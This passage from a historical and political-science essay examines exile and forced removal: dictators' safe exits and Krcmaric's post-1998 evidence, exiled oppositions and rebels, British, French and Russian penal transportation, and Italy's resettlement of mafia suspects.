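Before 1998, culpable and other leaders went into exile at almost the same rate. Afterwards, culpable leaders were about seven times less likely to do so in this early version, and about six times less likely in the published article, *Should I Stay or Should I Go?* (2018). The rate for other leaders hardly changed. This is evidence against a rival explanation, the end of the Cold War, which removed the superpowers' reasons for sheltering old clients and so should have made exile harder for all leaders. Krcmaric also searched for the year in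 which culpable leaders' exile rate changed most, without specifying a year in advance, and found 1997, the last year before the arrest.

The size of the effect is very uncertain, because rulers seldom go into exile in any given year. Given the margin of error in the early version, the odds of exile for a culpable leader after 1998 could have been anywhere from one and a half to forty times lower than for another leader. It is also hard to attribute the effect to Pinochet's arrest in particular, because governments agreed to create the International Criminal Court in the same year. Krcmaric replies that the court could not take cases until 2002 and has no police, so the treaty alone should not have frightened anyone. The distinction matters little here, since both events would have given rulers reason to think exile had become less safe.

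Kubota and colleagues offer some evidence against Krcmaric. They plotted the human rights records of their exiled leaders on a five-point scale and saw no sign that leaders who went into exile after the late 1990s had been less abusive than earlier ones. If the worst rulers had stopped leaving, the average exile should have had a cleaner record. However, Krcmaric's test is more direct, because the plot leaves out rulers who stayed, and a five-point scale of abuses is a different measure from his threshold of a thousand deliberate killings.

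His evidence on war is weaker. If culpable rulers no longer have anywhere to go, wars against them should last longer. Krcmaric compared 268 conflicts between a government and a rebel group that began from 1960 to 1997 with 94 that began from 1998 to 2010. In the later period, a conflict with a culpable leader in power was about half as likely to end at any given moment as one without. In the earlier period it was about a fifth less likely to end, a difference that could be chance. The theory predicts a change between the two periods, but that change could also be chance. A rough calculation from his estimates puts it at 1.3 times its standard error, and researchers usually want about 2. The same calculation for exile gives 2.3. The evidence is therefore fairly good that culpable rulers became less willing to leave, but only suggestive that their wars became longer as a result.

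Refusing exile to rulers who commit atrocities can lengthen wars, but it also gives rulers who want to keep that option a reason not to commit them. *The Justice Dilemma*, Krcmaric's 2015 dissertation, finds that leaders were about five times less likely to commit mass atrocities after 1998 than before. Many other things changed between the Cold War and the 2000s, so the threat of prosecution can't explain the whole drop. But even a fraction of that effect would be valuable, and it would disappear if every ruler could count on safe exile whatever he had done. Governments therefore have to weigh promising a ruler safety to end a current war against refusing it to discourage future massacres.

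### How Charles Taylor lost his safe exit

Charles Taylor was president of Liberia during a civil war, and his forces had also committed atrocities in neighbouring Sierra Leone. In 2003 he gave up power in return for exile in Nigeria. The Nigerian president, Olusegun Obasanjo, said publicly that he would not hand Taylor over to an international court.

Foreign governments, including some that had helped to arrange the deal, then pressed Nigeria to hand Taylor over. President George W. Bush refused to meet Obasanjo until it did. Nigeria gave Taylor up in 2006, and a UN-backed court for Sierra Leone later sentenced Taylor to fifty years in prison.

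Krcmaric uses the case to show how little pressure it can take to make a host stop protecting an exiled ruler. A ruler in office has an army and is fighting for his life. Once he is in exile, his safety depends on a host that gains almost nothing from having him there, so even modest pressure may be enough to change the host's mind. Outsiders who promise not to apply that pressure also have a commitment problem, because they can break the promise once he has left his army behind.

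Breaking the promise to Taylor seems to have done Liberians little harm. He had been out of power for nearly three years, the war had ended, and his victims in Sierra Leone got a trial. But the next ruler to receive such an offer has less reason to trust it, which also hurts the people waiting for him to leave. Because this harm falls on a different country, each government that breaks such a promise may find it worth doing.

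Gambia's president, Yahya Jammeh, lost an election in December 2016 and refused to step down, and West African states threatened to remove him by force. *Where Do Ousted Dictators Go?*, by Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch, reports that he left for Equatorial Guinea in January 2017, after the regional bloc, the African Union and the United Nations jointly pledged to respect his security and rights. They also promised that no country would be punished for taking him in. The negotiators seem to have understood the weakness that had undone Taylor's deal, and this promise addressed it. Equatorial Guinea was also less exposed to demands for a trial, because it was a dictatorship that had not joined the International Criminal Court.

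That choice was fairly typical. Although 52 countries have hosted at least one exiled dictator since 1946, dictators in Krcmaric and Escribà-Folch's data favour nearby countries and former colonial powers, and tend to avoid democracies other than powerful allies. So a ruler who picks his own destination is likely to choose a country that is close to home and won't give him up. Living nearby makes it easier for him to interfere.

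Most exiled leaders stay physically safe. Assassins killed only two of the leaders who died abroad in Kubota and colleagues' dataset: Juan José Torres of Bolivia and Anastasio Somoza of Nicaragua.

### Ben Ali and Vieira

Zine El Abidine Ben Ali, the president of Tunisia, fled in January 2011 after weeks of protest. France refused to take him. Saudi Arabia accepted him but banned him from political activity, and he rarely appeared in the media again. A Tunisian court sentenced him to life in prison over the killing of protesters. He died in Saudi Arabia in 2019, never having returned to Tunisia.

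João Bernardo Vieira took power in Guinea-Bissau in 1980, lost a civil war in 1999 and went into exile in Portugal. In March 2005 the country's parliament granted him an amnesty. He returned two months later and won that year's presidential election. Soldiers killed him in 2009, while he was in office.

Kubota and colleagues use Ben Ali as an example of an exile that turned out badly. It did for him, but Tunisians might see it differently. He left before the protests could turn into a civil war like Libya's, and he didn't trouble them afterwards. Vieira's exile went better for him, but it only postponed the question of who would rule Guinea-Bissau.

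The Saudi ban probably helped. A host can read an exile's letters, limit his visitors and threaten to send him away, so it can do much of what a prison would do with far fewer resources. But Ben Ali also faced a life sentence if he went home, while Vieira had an amnesty. A similar ban would not have stopped Vieira from accepting his parliament's offer, and Ben Ali would have had to get past the Tunisian courts even without one. The policies of both the host and the home country matter, but two cases are too few to separate their effects.

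### Exiled oppositions

Most political exiles are opponents whom a government has driven out in the hope of silencing them, not former rulers. Isabelle DeSisto and Elizabeth Nugent's *Is exile a dead end* (Good Authority, 2026) describes a new dataset for testing whether exile silences opponents. For each episode on a list of revolutionary episodes around the world from 1900 to 2014, the dataset records whether any of the challengers had been in exile during the year before it began. In 31% of the episodes, at least one had.

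Those revolutions lasted longer and killed more people, even after the researchers adjusted for factors such as the revolution's aims and whether it was urban or rural. The pattern was strongest when the exiles led the movement themselves or won support from foreign governments. Exiles in a neighbouring country or elsewhere in the same region were also more likely to escalate a revolution than those who had settled far away. In 1978 and 1979, for example, Sandinista fighters crossed into Nicaragua from Costa Rica and helped to overthrow Somoza.

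This fits Boulding's loss-of-strength gradient and is more relevant to removal than data on wars between states. It does not show that exile itself makes revolutions bloodier, because brutal governments both drive more people out and kill more people during revolts, which is hard to adjust for fully. The dataset also starts from revolutions, so it leaves out opponents who went abroad and gave up. If exile silences nine opponents and makes the tenth more dangerous, only the tenth will appear in the data. DeSisto and Nugent add that exiled challengers do not necessarily make a revolution more likely to succeed.

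Inclusive Peace's *Trajectories of Exile Movements* (2025) examines 41 exiled opposition groups from the twentieth and twenty-first centuries. Most spent decades abroad. When groups returned after more than a few years, it was generally because a new resistance movement inside the country or an invading army had brought down the government. Armed groups faded fastest, perhaps because they have to keep carrying out attacks to prove they still exist. A government-in-exile can survive by meeting occasionally, and the council of the Belarusian Democratic Republic has lasted for 107 years. The 41 groups are not a random sample, and groups that collapsed within months are easy to miss. Still, they suggest that an exile's chances of returning depend heavily on what happens at home, as Napoleon's did in 1815.

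### Exiled rebel leaders

Unlike a deposed ruler, a rebel leader who goes into exile usually leaves behind an organisation that is still armed. *The Narrowing Path* (Kim 2024) found that 101 of 439 rebel leaders active between 1989 and 2017 had gone into exile at least once.

Some exiled rebel leaders became less dangerous. Laurent Nkunda led a rebel group in eastern Congo until he went to Rwanda in 2009, after which the group changed its leader and became much less active. But Rwanda had arrested him, so this was closer to confinement than to free exile. Some of his former fighters also later formed M23, a rebel group that captured the city of Goma in 2012 and again in 2025. Other exiles kept leading from a safer place. The Afghan commander Gulbuddin Hekmatyar ran his organisation from abroad for 22 years, and the Chadian rebel Erdimi did the same for 17. Kim points out that an exiled leader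 can prolong a war with less burden and risk to himself, which lowers c in the test for whether an exile stays away. Distance normally raises c by making it harder for the exile to fight, but not if other people do the fighting.

Exile can also displace the harm to the host country. The Palestinian leader Yasser Arafat fought the Jordanian government while based in Jordan, and his later presence in Lebanon prompted an Israeli invasion. Foday Sankoh, who led a rebellion in Sierra Leone, spent part of the 1990s in Liberia. Kim argues that his stay soured relations between the two countries and contributed to the conditions for Liberia's second civil war.

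Exiles can also change a host country's politics more peacefully. *The political legacy of displacement* (2026) examines places that received refugees from the losing Republican side in the Spanish Civil War. Voters there moved from the Socialists towards the Communists, and these places had more resistance activity. Refugees continued to live near the old camps, and the political effects lasted for decades.

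Kim finds that international prosecution seems to discourage culpable rulers from leaving, but it encourages culpable rebels to leave, which complicates the design of a safe exit. A ruler is safest at home, so the threat of arrest abroad keeps him there. A rebel is in danger at home and would often prefer an amnesty to exile, but a government committed to punishing war crimes finds it harder to grant one. During peace talks with the Ugandan government in 2006, Joseph Kony, the leader of the Lord's Resistance Army, reportedly asked his lawyers whether an amnesty would protect him from the International Criminal Court. It would not, and he abandoned the talks and disappeared across the border.

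### Assad in Moscow

In *Leaders, Exile, and the Dilemmas of International Justice*, Krcmaric (2018) named Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, and Gaddafi as brutal rulers who preferred to cling to power rather than retire abroad. Assad fled to Russia in December 2024 as rebels closed in on Damascus.

Bashar al-Assad's flight to Russia is weaker evidence against the theory than it seems. He had fought for more than thirteen years and left only when the war was lost. His host was also unusual, because Russia does not belong to the International Criminal Court and is much harder to pressure than Nigeria was. A culpable ruler may still have a safe exit with a protector like that, but few rulers have such a protector.

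Assad himself seems to have been quiet. DeSisto and Nugent cite a *New York Times* investigation that found him dining out, shopping and playing video games. *Bashar Assad's lonely Moscow exile* (Perry, 2026) reports that he lives under guard, splitting his time between a Moscow penthouse and a villa outside the city, and that Vladimir Putin appears to have little use for him.

Others from Assad's circle have been more active than he has. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Assad's cousin Rami Makhlouf and former military intelligence chief Kamal Hassan were spending millions of dollars in rival efforts to recruit fighters on the Syrian coast. Many Alawites, the religious minority Assad belongs to, live there. In March 2025, gunmen loyal to the old government attacked security forces on the coast, and fighters on the new government's side responded by killing hundreds of Alawite civilians.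 A study of only the exiled ruler's actions would miss most of this. After Assad left for Moscow, Syria still had to deal with his officers, his relatives' money and his frightened former supporters.

In August 2026 a Syrian court sentenced Assad to death for war crimes and crimes against humanity (Cochino, 2026, *Fostul președinte al Siriei Bashar al-Assad a fost condamnat la moarte*). Later that month the Russian government said that it had taken him and his family in for humanitarian reasons, not political ones (Ψαράκη, 2026, *Ρωσία*). Russia now wants good relations with the government that replaced him, so sheltering him works against Russia's interests, as sheltering Taylor worked against Nigeria's. Giving him up would also hurt Russia, because other rulers who rely on its protection would notice.

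## What did penal transportation do for the countries that sent convicts and the places that received them?

Exiled rulers like Assad are few, and each needs a willing host. From the seventeenth century to the twentieth, European governments also removed large numbers of ordinary offenders, mostly to territories they ruled themselves. Britain alone transported at least 378,000 people between 1615 and 1939, according to *Convict Transportation and Life-Course Offending* (Godfrey and Maxwell-Stewart, 2023). Most convicts were poor, had no followers and lived under guard, so nobody feared that they would return and seize power. We can therefore learn little from their history about containing a powerful agent, but more about what makes removed people want to return and what happens to the places that receive them.

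### Three systems

In 1615 James I agreed to spare condemned prisoners who were strong enough to work overseas. The Transportation Act of 1717 extended the punishment to less serious felonies. It also paid merchants to take every convict, when previously they could choose those who would sell for a good price. In America the merchants sold each convict's labour, usually in Maryland or Virginia. Buyers preferred ordinary indentured servants, who served for about four years on average. Maxwell-Stewart, in *Transportation from Britain and Ireland, 1615-1875*, argues that the minimum sentence of seven years had no legal logic and simply made convicts competitive in that market.

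The American Revolution ended this trade. Britain tried sending convicts to guard its slave-trading forts in West Africa, where many died and others ran away, some to the Dutch, who were at war with Britain. Officials then considered something close to pure removal, a plan to put convicts on an island about 320 kilometres up the Gambia River and leave them to run their own affairs. A parliamentary committee criticised the plan in 1785, partly because so many would die and partly because it saw no good purpose in a colony of convicts "without any other Government or Control" than their own. The government chose New South Wales instead. *Perish or Prosper* (2003), a history of transportation law, notes that the basic law stayed the same for decades after the move to Australia, although conditions there were very different.

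Russian exile to Siberia was larger and looser. Beer (2017), in *The House of the Dead*, estimates that more than a million prisoners and family members were sent east between the start of the nineteenth century and the 1917 revolution. Some first served a term of hard labour, which Peter the Great had introduced in 1696. Others went straight to a village, often on an official's order and without a trial. In 1900 Russia's own prison administration called exile a "prison without walls".

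France modelled its system of transportation on Britain's Australian colonies, but began in earnest only when most of those colonies had stopped taking convicts. An 1852 decree sent the inmates of the French port prisons to Guiana, in South America, where planters were short of labour after the abolition of slavery. An 1854 law made the system permanent. As *A Global History of Convicts and Penal Colonies* (2018) explains, the law also introduced *doublage*, which required convicts to stay in the colony after their release. A convict sentenced to less than eight years had to stay for a further period equal to his sentence, and one with a longer sentence had to stay for life.

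| | Main period | Number of people | Rules on return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain to North America | 1718–1776 | About 50,000 | Free to return after the sentence, usually seven or fourteen years, but death for returning early |
| Britain to Australia | 1788–1868 | About 168,000 | The same, although Parliament replaced the death penalty in 1834 with transportation for life |
| Russia to Siberia | Seventeenth century to 1917 | More than a million after 1800, including families | Often no right of return after hard labour, but fixed terms for many political exiles |
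| France to Guiana and New Caledonia | 1852–1938 | About 52,000 to Guiana and 20,000 to New Caledonia | *Doublage* for criminals, and occasional amnesties for political prisoners |

### Did transportation reduce crime in Britain?

Transportation could have reduced crime in Britain by deterring people from offending or by removing offenders from the country. Removal must have prevented some crime, but prison also keeps offenders away from the public. If a thief would otherwise have stolen four times a year, seven years in Australia would prevent 28 thefts in Britain, and so would seven years in an English prison. Removal prevents more crime in Britain than prison does only if the thief stays abroad after his sentence. If he keeps stealing in Australia, his thefts have moved there rather than stopped.

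The evidence that transportation deterred crime is weak. The philosopher Jeremy Bentham, who wanted the government to build a model prison instead, complained that a punishment on the other side of the world set no example to people in England. By the middle of the eighteenth century, many people in Britain thought transportation to America was becoming less frightening, and reports of high living standards later raised the same doubt about Australia. In 1863 a homeless man named Samuel Speed set fire to a haystack in Oxfordshire because he wanted to spend some time in a warm cell, and he was sentenced to seven years' transportation.

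Changes in the crime rate can't show whether transportation reduced crime in Britain, because too many other things changed at the same time. Maxwell-Stewart finds that the number of convicts transported fell whenever Britain was at war, partly because the army took in men who might otherwise have been out of work and stealing. Convictions rose again when the soldiers came home. The years from 1776 to 1787, when Britain transported hardly anyone, are a poor test because they include both a war and a large demobilisation. Recorded theft and violence in England fell from about the 1850s until the First World War, while transportation shrank and stopped. Better policing and rising wages may explain that fall, so it doesn't prove that transportation had no effect, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Britain needed transportation to keep crime down.

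Historians have better evidence on whether convicts reoffended. Between 1850 and 1868, men convicted of similar crimes might serve their sentences in either Britain or Western Australia, which comes close to a natural experiment. Historians can make this kind of comparison on a large scale using the Digital Panopticon, a database that links the records of 90,000 people convicted at London's Old Bailey.

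Transportation to Western Australia had poor results. In *Jeremy Bentham and Australia* (Causer, Finn and Schofield, 2022), Katherine Roscoe and Barry Godfrey report that transported men made up two-thirds of the defendants in the magistrates' courts of Perth and Fremantle from 1862 to 1868. Over the thirty years from 1861, the colony's Supreme Court convicted nearly one in ten transported men, mostly of property crimes. According to a preliminary figure in *The Story of Australia's Last Convicts* (Williams and Godfrey, 2018), about 80% of the men on the last convict ship, which landed in January 1868, broke a rule or committed a crime while still under sentence. That figure excludes the ship's Irish political prisoners.

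These figures make the convicts look more dangerous than they were. The colony had only 7,186 European inhabitants in 1851 and received nearly 10,000 convicts over the next seventeen years, so convicts and former convicts were bound to account for many of its court cases. The police also watched them closely. A convict on early release had to carry a pass, report to a magistrate and be home by ten at night, which gave him more rules to break and made it more likely that someone would notice when he broke one. The 80% figure includes absconding and possession of contraband. Most of the later offences were drunkenness and vagrancy, and Williams and Godfrey conclude that few men committed serious crimes after they arrived.

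Comparing these men directly with British prisoners is harder. From 1853 offenders with shorter sentences stayed in Britain, so the men sent to Australia had probably committed worse crimes. An earlier study of persistent offenders in north-west England, which the Digital Panopticon summarises, found that 40% stopped offending before they died, but those men lived a generation later and under different policing, so the figure isn't a fair comparison. Roscoe and Godfrey think that neither transportation nor any alternative to it has succeeded in reforming prisoners. On their figures, its clearest advantage was that it cost less, at about £12 a year for each convict in Western Australia compared with about £33 in a British prison.

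### Why most convicts stayed in Australia

When their sentences ended, most convicts were legally free to go home, but few did. They had to pay for the expensive passage themselves, and most had better prospects where they were. In the test for whether an exile stays away, the prize V for a convict was how much more his old life in Britain offered than his new one, and for many V was close to nothing.

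Arthur Phillip, the first governor of New South Wales, gave former convicts 20 to 80 acres of land. Convicts still under sentence could earn wages in the early years, because the government claimed their labour only during fixed hours and left them free from midday on Saturday until Monday morning. Archaeologists working in the Rocks, the district of Sydney where many convicts and former convicts lived, have found signs that they ate more protein than working people in Britain, and some owned Chinese porcelain. *Children of convicts transported to Australia grew up taller than their peers* (Godfrey and Maxwell-Stuart) reports that convicts' children born in the Australian colonies grew taller than they would have if their parents had stayed at home.

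After 1822 the government stopped giving small plots to former convicts and gave land only to migrants with at least £500. It assigned most convicts to private masters, and the colony's chief justice considered assigned convicts slaves for all practical purposes. Yet most convicts stayed after their release, which suggests that wages and distance mattered at least as much as free land. Work and family also help explain why many convicts gave up crime. The Digital Panopticon reviews studies of offenders' whole lives, which find that steady jobs slow offending considerably and that marriage often helps.

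Convicts in America also found plenty of work, but many came home, some before their sentences had ended. The Atlantic crossing took only weeks, and growing trade made it easier to find a ship. Getting home from Australia without permission was extremely difficult. In 1791 William and Mary Bryant, their two children and seven other convicts stole a boat in Sydney and sailed it to Timor in 69 days. The Dutch authorities there handed them over to a British captain, and William and both children died before Mary reached London.

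Britain kept released convicts in New South Wales mainly through wages and distance, while France tried to keep them in Guiana by law. *Doublage* forced them to stay but did not turn them into settlers, and most had little to stay for. The first camps were so unhealthy that the authorities abandoned several within a few years. From 1852 to 1866, only 899 convicts obtained land, only 130 married, and just 20 women and children came from France to join a convict. Malaria and yellow fever would have made Guiana harder to settle than New South Wales under any policy, so the comparison isn't a clean test of compulsion against incentives.

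Some convicts had organised support outside the colony, which the typical thief lacked. The last convict ship to Western Australia carried several dozen Fenians, who had fought or plotted for Irish independence. In 1876 six of the Fenians still imprisoned at Fremantle escaped on the *Catalpa*, a whaling ship that Irish Americans had bought for the purpose. A colonial steamer caught up with it but let it go because it was flying the American flag. The Fenians were as far from home as any other convict, but their supporters could pay for a ship. A powerful agent is more likely to resemble the Fenians than Samuel Speed, who served his sentence, worked on the colony's bridges and died in Perth in 1938.

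### Escapes from Siberia

At the end of the 1890s, Siberia had about 300,000 exiles on its official registers, and the authorities did not know where roughly a third of them were. The missing share was even higher in the far east of the territory. Russians called these fugitives General Cuckoo's army because so many set off in spring, when the cuckoo began to call. Most never got back to European Russia. They wandered through Siberia, begging and stealing, and often gave false names when the police caught them.

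Siberia had plenty of land, but exiles had little chance of making a living from it. The state fed and housed people in its prisons but gave exiles almost nothing. *A Global History of Convicts and Penal Colonies* describes a prisoner named Dmitrii Iakovlev who reached his place of exile, answered a few questions in a wooden office and was told he was free to go. He was so astonished that he stood there until someone led him out. Established villagers resisted giving land to exiles, many of whom did not know how to farm. Jobs were also scarce, although thousands of exiles and prisoners found work when the government built the railways. Exiles who could not find work had a strong reason to leave, and there were few people to stop them.

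The Russian government hoped exile would both punish criminals and populate Siberia. Beer concludes that it failed at both, and that destitute vagabonds committed widespread crime against the people already living there. Exile displaced European Russia's offenders to Siberia, where peasants had to deal with them. From 1900 the government largely stopped exiling people for ordinary crimes, but it continued to exile its political opponents.

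### Did exile train the revolutionaries?

Beer also argues that these political exiles turned Siberia into a "laboratory of revolution". The tsars had meant it to be a quarantine where republicans, nationalists and socialists could do no harm, but in Beer's account exile became the defining experience of the people who later ruled the Soviet Union.

Leon Trotsky's memories of his exile on the River Lena, from 1900 to 1902, support part of this. In a passage quoted in Spartacus Educational's *Prison Camps in Siberia*, he describes exiles in scattered settlements writing to each other constantly. So many wanted to escape that they had to take turns, and local peasants influenced by earlier exiles smuggled them out. Trotsky left hidden under hay in a peasant's cart. The government had helped revolutionaries from all over the empire to meet by sending them to the same region.

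Lenin's exile was more comfortable than most. The government exiled him to Shushenskoye, a village in southern Siberia, from 1897 to 1900. He received books and letters, married Nadezhda Krupskaya and finished a long study of Russian capitalism. In 1899 he and sixteen other exiled Marxists met to sign a protest against comrades who wanted to focus on wages and working conditions. He served his full term, and within a year he had gone abroad and started a revolutionary newspaper, *Iskra*.

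Exile to Siberia clearly didn't stop Lenin, and it gave him time to write and people to argue with. He was already a revolutionary before then, helping to lead a Marxist organisation in St Petersburg when the police arrested him in 1895. He did most of his later organising from western Europe, and would probably have done much the same if he had never been sent to Siberia.

Stalin's case is more mixed. He had also been an organiser before his first arrest. He escaped from his first Siberian exile within a few months, in January 1904, and from exile at Narym in 1912 after about six weeks. The next year the authorities sent him to the Turukhansk region in the far north. After hearing that he planned to escape again, they moved him to a hamlet near the Arctic Circle and assigned a policeman to watch him. He stayed in Siberia until 1917. He spent much of that time fishing and hunting, wrote little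 and quarrelled with Yakov Sverdlov, another Bolshevik exile. The government finally kept Stalin in Siberia by combining real distance with a guard, as Britain had done with Napoleon on St Helena, but it could not have done this for 300,000 people.

The strongest objection to the idea of a laboratory is that the government chose to exile people who were already committed radicals, so many future Soviet leaders would have passed through Siberia even if exile had taught them nothing. Exiles who lost interest, fell ill or died did not become leaders, and histories of the revolution seldom mention them. Semion Kanatchikov, a metalworker exiled in 1900 for his part in radical circles, remained active in the workers' movement, and the authorities eventually sent him to Siberia for six years. His persistence could reflect what he learned in exile or the beliefs he already held.

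The government sent revolutionaries thousands of kilometres away to Siberia, but their treatment there also helped them by winning support abroad. In the late 1880s the American journalist George Kennan published a series of articles on the cruelty of Siberian exile, and reports followed of soldiers and prison officials killing or flogging political exiles. People who had escaped then found sympathetic audiences from London to New York.

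When workers and soldiers overthrew the tsar in the February Revolution of 1917, Lenin was in Switzerland and Stalin was in Siberia. Removal was still working in the limited sense that it kept both men out of the capital. The new government then declared an amnesty, the exiles came home, and the Bolsheviks seized power about eight months later. Like the exiled opposition groups that returned only when a government fell, Lenin and Stalin depended on events at home that they had not started.

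### The people who already lived there

Several hundred thousand people, perhaps as many as a million, lived in Australia when British ships brought the first convicts in 1788. By 1900, about 100,000 Aboriginal people remained. Disease killed many of them, starting with a smallpox epidemic around Sydney in 1789. Settlers killed others and took the land and water that the survivors depended on.

Transportation was not the only cause of Aboriginal dispossession. Western Australia began as a free colony in 1829, and its governor led a massacre of Noongar people at Pinjarra in 1834, long before any convicts arrived. But the British first settled New South Wales in order to put convicts there, and for most of the next sixty years convicts were the colonists' main source of labour, as Meredith and Oxley note in *The convict economy*. *Networks of resistance*, a 2025 lecture by Maxwell-Stewart,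 Schwarz and Quinlan, says the British "stole time from thieves in order to steal a continent." Convicts cleared the land, built the roads and looked after the sheep that pushed Aboriginal people out.

Some convicts also took part in killing Aboriginal people. In 1838, at Myall Creek in New South Wales, eleven convicts and former convicts joined a free settler in murdering at least 28, most of them women, children and old men. The free settler escaped, but the colony hanged seven of the others, a rare punishment for killing Aboriginal people.

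In Tasmania, then called Van Diemen's Land, the colonists later removed the original inhabitants. Several thousand Aboriginal people had lived there before 1803. After years of fighting, a government agent named George Augustus Robinson persuaded most of the survivors to leave the Tasmanian mainland in the early 1830s, and told many of them they could return. They had no way to enforce that promise, and the government kept about 200 of them on Flinders Island, where most died of disease. Only 47 were still alive when the government closed the settlement in 1847.

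Colonial governments also imprisoned Aboriginal people and reoffending convicts on smaller islands around the Australian coast (Roscoe 2018). Western Australia sent 3,676 Aboriginal prisoners to Rottnest Island between 1838 and 1931, and about 400 died there. Noongar people regarded the island as forbidden, and officials knew they were terrified of being sent there. Many prisoners had only killed livestock on land that had recently been theirs. In 1883 the colonial secretary, Malcolm Fraser, said that "the wholesale deportation of the natives" was one way to protect settlers from sheep stealing. Roscoe and Godfrey add that imprisoning these men opened up land for settlers, because it disrupted Aboriginal communities and left fewer people to resist.

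The French did similar damage in New Caledonia, where they took land from the Kanak people for convicts, settlers and cattle. The Kanaks rebelled in 1878. France had deported more than 4,000 people to New Caledonia after crushing the Paris Commune, a revolutionary government that held Paris for two months in 1871. One of them, Louise Michel, helped the Kanaks, but other Communards volunteered to fight against them. An amnesty in 1880 let the Communards return to France, but the Kanaks had permanently lost much of their land.

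People already lived off the land in Australia and New Caledonia, so neither was a separate resource domain. The British treated Australia as land that belonged to nobody, which let them disregard its inhabitants in their planning.

### Why colonists refused more convicts

Whether colonists welcomed convicts depended largely on whether they hired workers or competed with convicts for work. Maxwell-Stewart and colleagues estimate that keeping a convict farm worker cost 59% of a free worker's wage. Landowners who used convicts saved a great deal of money, and free workers' wages fell. Free workers in America had also complained that convicts lowered their wages. Some Americans objected to the crimes convicts committed as well, and in 1751 Benjamin Franklin suggested sending rattlesnakes to Britain in return.

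In Australia, opposition to transportation grew after an 1838 parliamentary report compared convict labour to slavery and described colonial society as violent and sexually corrupt. Free colonists resented this portrait, and many decided that to improve their reputation they had to stop taking convicts. Britain ended transportation to New South Wales in 1840 and sent more convicts to Van Diemen's Land, where they now had to work for the government before private employers could hire them. Britain lost the support of many employers as a result, because they had to pay more for labour and compete with grain that convicts grew on government farms.

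Britain looked for other places to send convicts and met the same resistance. When a convict ship reached the Cape Colony in southern Africa in 1849, colonists refused to supply it, and after five months it sailed on to Van Diemen's Land. In 1851, prospectors found gold in eastern Australia, and thousands of people paid their own way to the region where Britain was sending criminals as punishment. The last convict ship reached Van Diemen's Land in 1853, and three years later the colony changed its name to Tasmania, partly to escape its reputation.

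Western Australia asked for convicts just as the other colonies were rejecting them, because it had attracted few free settlers and badly needed workers. A despatch in the official papers *Convict Discipline (Western Australia and Tasmania)* reports that in 1863 most free inhabitants still wanted the shipments to continue. The eastern colonies objected because a freed convict in Perth could take a ship to Melbourne or Adelaide, and many went looking for gold. Victoria had already passed a law in 1852 to keep out former convicts from Van Diemen's Land. Western Australia's employers got cheap labour while the neighbouring colonies bore part of the risk. Those colonies' objections helped to persuade Britain to stop transportation, and after 1868 Britain kept nearly all its convicts in prisons at home.

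## When did moving a dangerous group or animal move the danger too?

In 1956 Italy's parliament let courts make people they considered dangerous live in another town. A 1965 law dealt specifically with suspected members of the mafias, the criminal organisations of Sicily, Calabria and the area around Naples. Like penal transportation, the policy sent people to places where others already lived. But the people sent away included powerful bosses, whose organisations kept operating after they left.

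### Italy's forced resettlement

Italian legislators wanted the relocation law to cut mafia bosses off from their associates. *When the mafia comes to town* (Scognamiglio, 2018) explains that they saw organised crime as a product of southern society and assumed it could not develop elsewhere. The law also gave the authorities a way to deal with suspects when they lacked the evidence to charge them. *Eroding Civic Capital* (Calamunci and Frattini, 2025) traces the law to a Fascist measure for isolating political opponents.

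The Interior Ministry kept a list of towns, and a court chose one where it thought the police could easily watch the suspect. He had to live there for up to five years, report to the local police and tell the authorities before travelling far. Afterwards he could go home or stay. The police had earlier sent people to Ustica, a small island north of Sicily, but the islanders objected. In 1963 the head of the Italian police said his officers had failed to find another island and were using towns around the country instead.

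Scognamiglio counts 2,360 people resettled from 1961 to 1972, more than nine in ten of them outside the mafias' home regions. The average province outside those regions received about 29 people, or seven per 100,000 inhabitants. Parliament began to abolish the resettlement policy in 1988, and in 1994 its antimafia commission wrote that resettlement had "polluted the entire national territory". Gaspare Mutolo, a mafioso who became a state witness, thought the policy had been "a good thing" because it let mafiosi make new contacts and discover new cities.

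### Measuring the damage

Researchers disagree about how much of the mafias' spread the policy caused. About four million southerners moved north in the 1950s and 1960s, and some mafiosi would have gone with them anyway. Buonanno and Pazzona (2014), in *Migrating Mafias*, studied the policy and the migration together and concluded that the combination was crucial. They tracked mafia-type crimes in the north, such as extortion, bombings and kidnapping, according to Pacific Standard's *Mafias, Migrants, and a New Kind of Graft*. They argue that a boss could not rebuild an organisation alone, and that some migrants could not find work without a mafioso's help. Their figures probably miss many crimes, since mafias frighten victims into silence and were less violent in the north.

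Scognamiglio looked at 75 provinces outside the mafias' home regions and asked whether crime rose more in those that received more mafiosi relative to their population. Comparing changes matters because the authorities tended to choose provinces with little crime, so a simple comparison of crime rates could have made resettlement look harmless or even helpful. Scognamiglio found no conclusive effect on total crime or on murder. However, employment in construction, a convenient business for laundering money, rose by about 3% for each additional mafioso per 100,000 inhabitants. The effect came mainly from provinces where banking was less developed, which suggests that mafia money paid for building that legitimate lenders would not finance.

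The construction effect is surprisingly large. At the average rate of seven resettled mafiosi per 100,000 inhabitants, it implies that a province gained about a fifth more construction jobs. In an average province that is more than 2,000 jobs, or over 70 for each person resettled. This is possible, because one well-connected boss could bring in whole firms, but such a large effect could also mean that the provinces differed in some other way. Scognamiglio tries to rule this out by allowing for separate trends in each region and province.

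Calamunci and Frattini compared individual Italian towns by the share of households that paid the annual television licence fee, a measure of civic behaviour with no obvious link to crime. Households with a television owed the fee, but many did not pay it. After resettled mafiosi arrived, the share paying fell by 1.8 percentage points relative to towns that received none, and it stayed lower for decades. Calamunci and Frattini estimated the lost revenue at €47.5 million in one version of their paper and €25.9 million in another. The towns that received mafiosi also had more construction and mining firms, and more cases of extortion and labour racketeering.

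They suspect that organised crime wore away residents' sense of shared responsibility, but they lack the data to test this. It is also possible that residents stopped paying because they resented the government for sending gangsters to live among them. The policy did lasting damage in either case, but under the second explanation the mafiosi did not have to do anything to cause it.

### Bardonecchia and Verona

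Varese (2005), in *How Mafias Migrate*, compares two attempts by the 'Ndrangheta, the Calabrian mafia, to establish itself in northern Italy. Varese sees a mafia mainly as a seller of protection, which settles disputes, enforces deals and scares off competitors for people who can't or won't go to the authorities. A boss in a new town therefore needs customers as well as a willingness to use violence.

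Bardonecchia, an Alpine town, had about 3,000 inhabitants in 1971. Tourism created a building boom there in the 1960s, and work on a motorway and a tunnel to France followed. Local firms hired southern migrants illegally to save on wages and insurance. These workers had no union, and their employers could hardly ask the state to settle disputes with them. Rocco Lo Presti, a Calabrian, supplied the workers. He and his cousin Francesco Mazzaferro also controlled which firms could enter the market and used violence against those that resisted. The parliamentary antimafia commission estimated that 70–80% of the town's labour force had found work through the racket.

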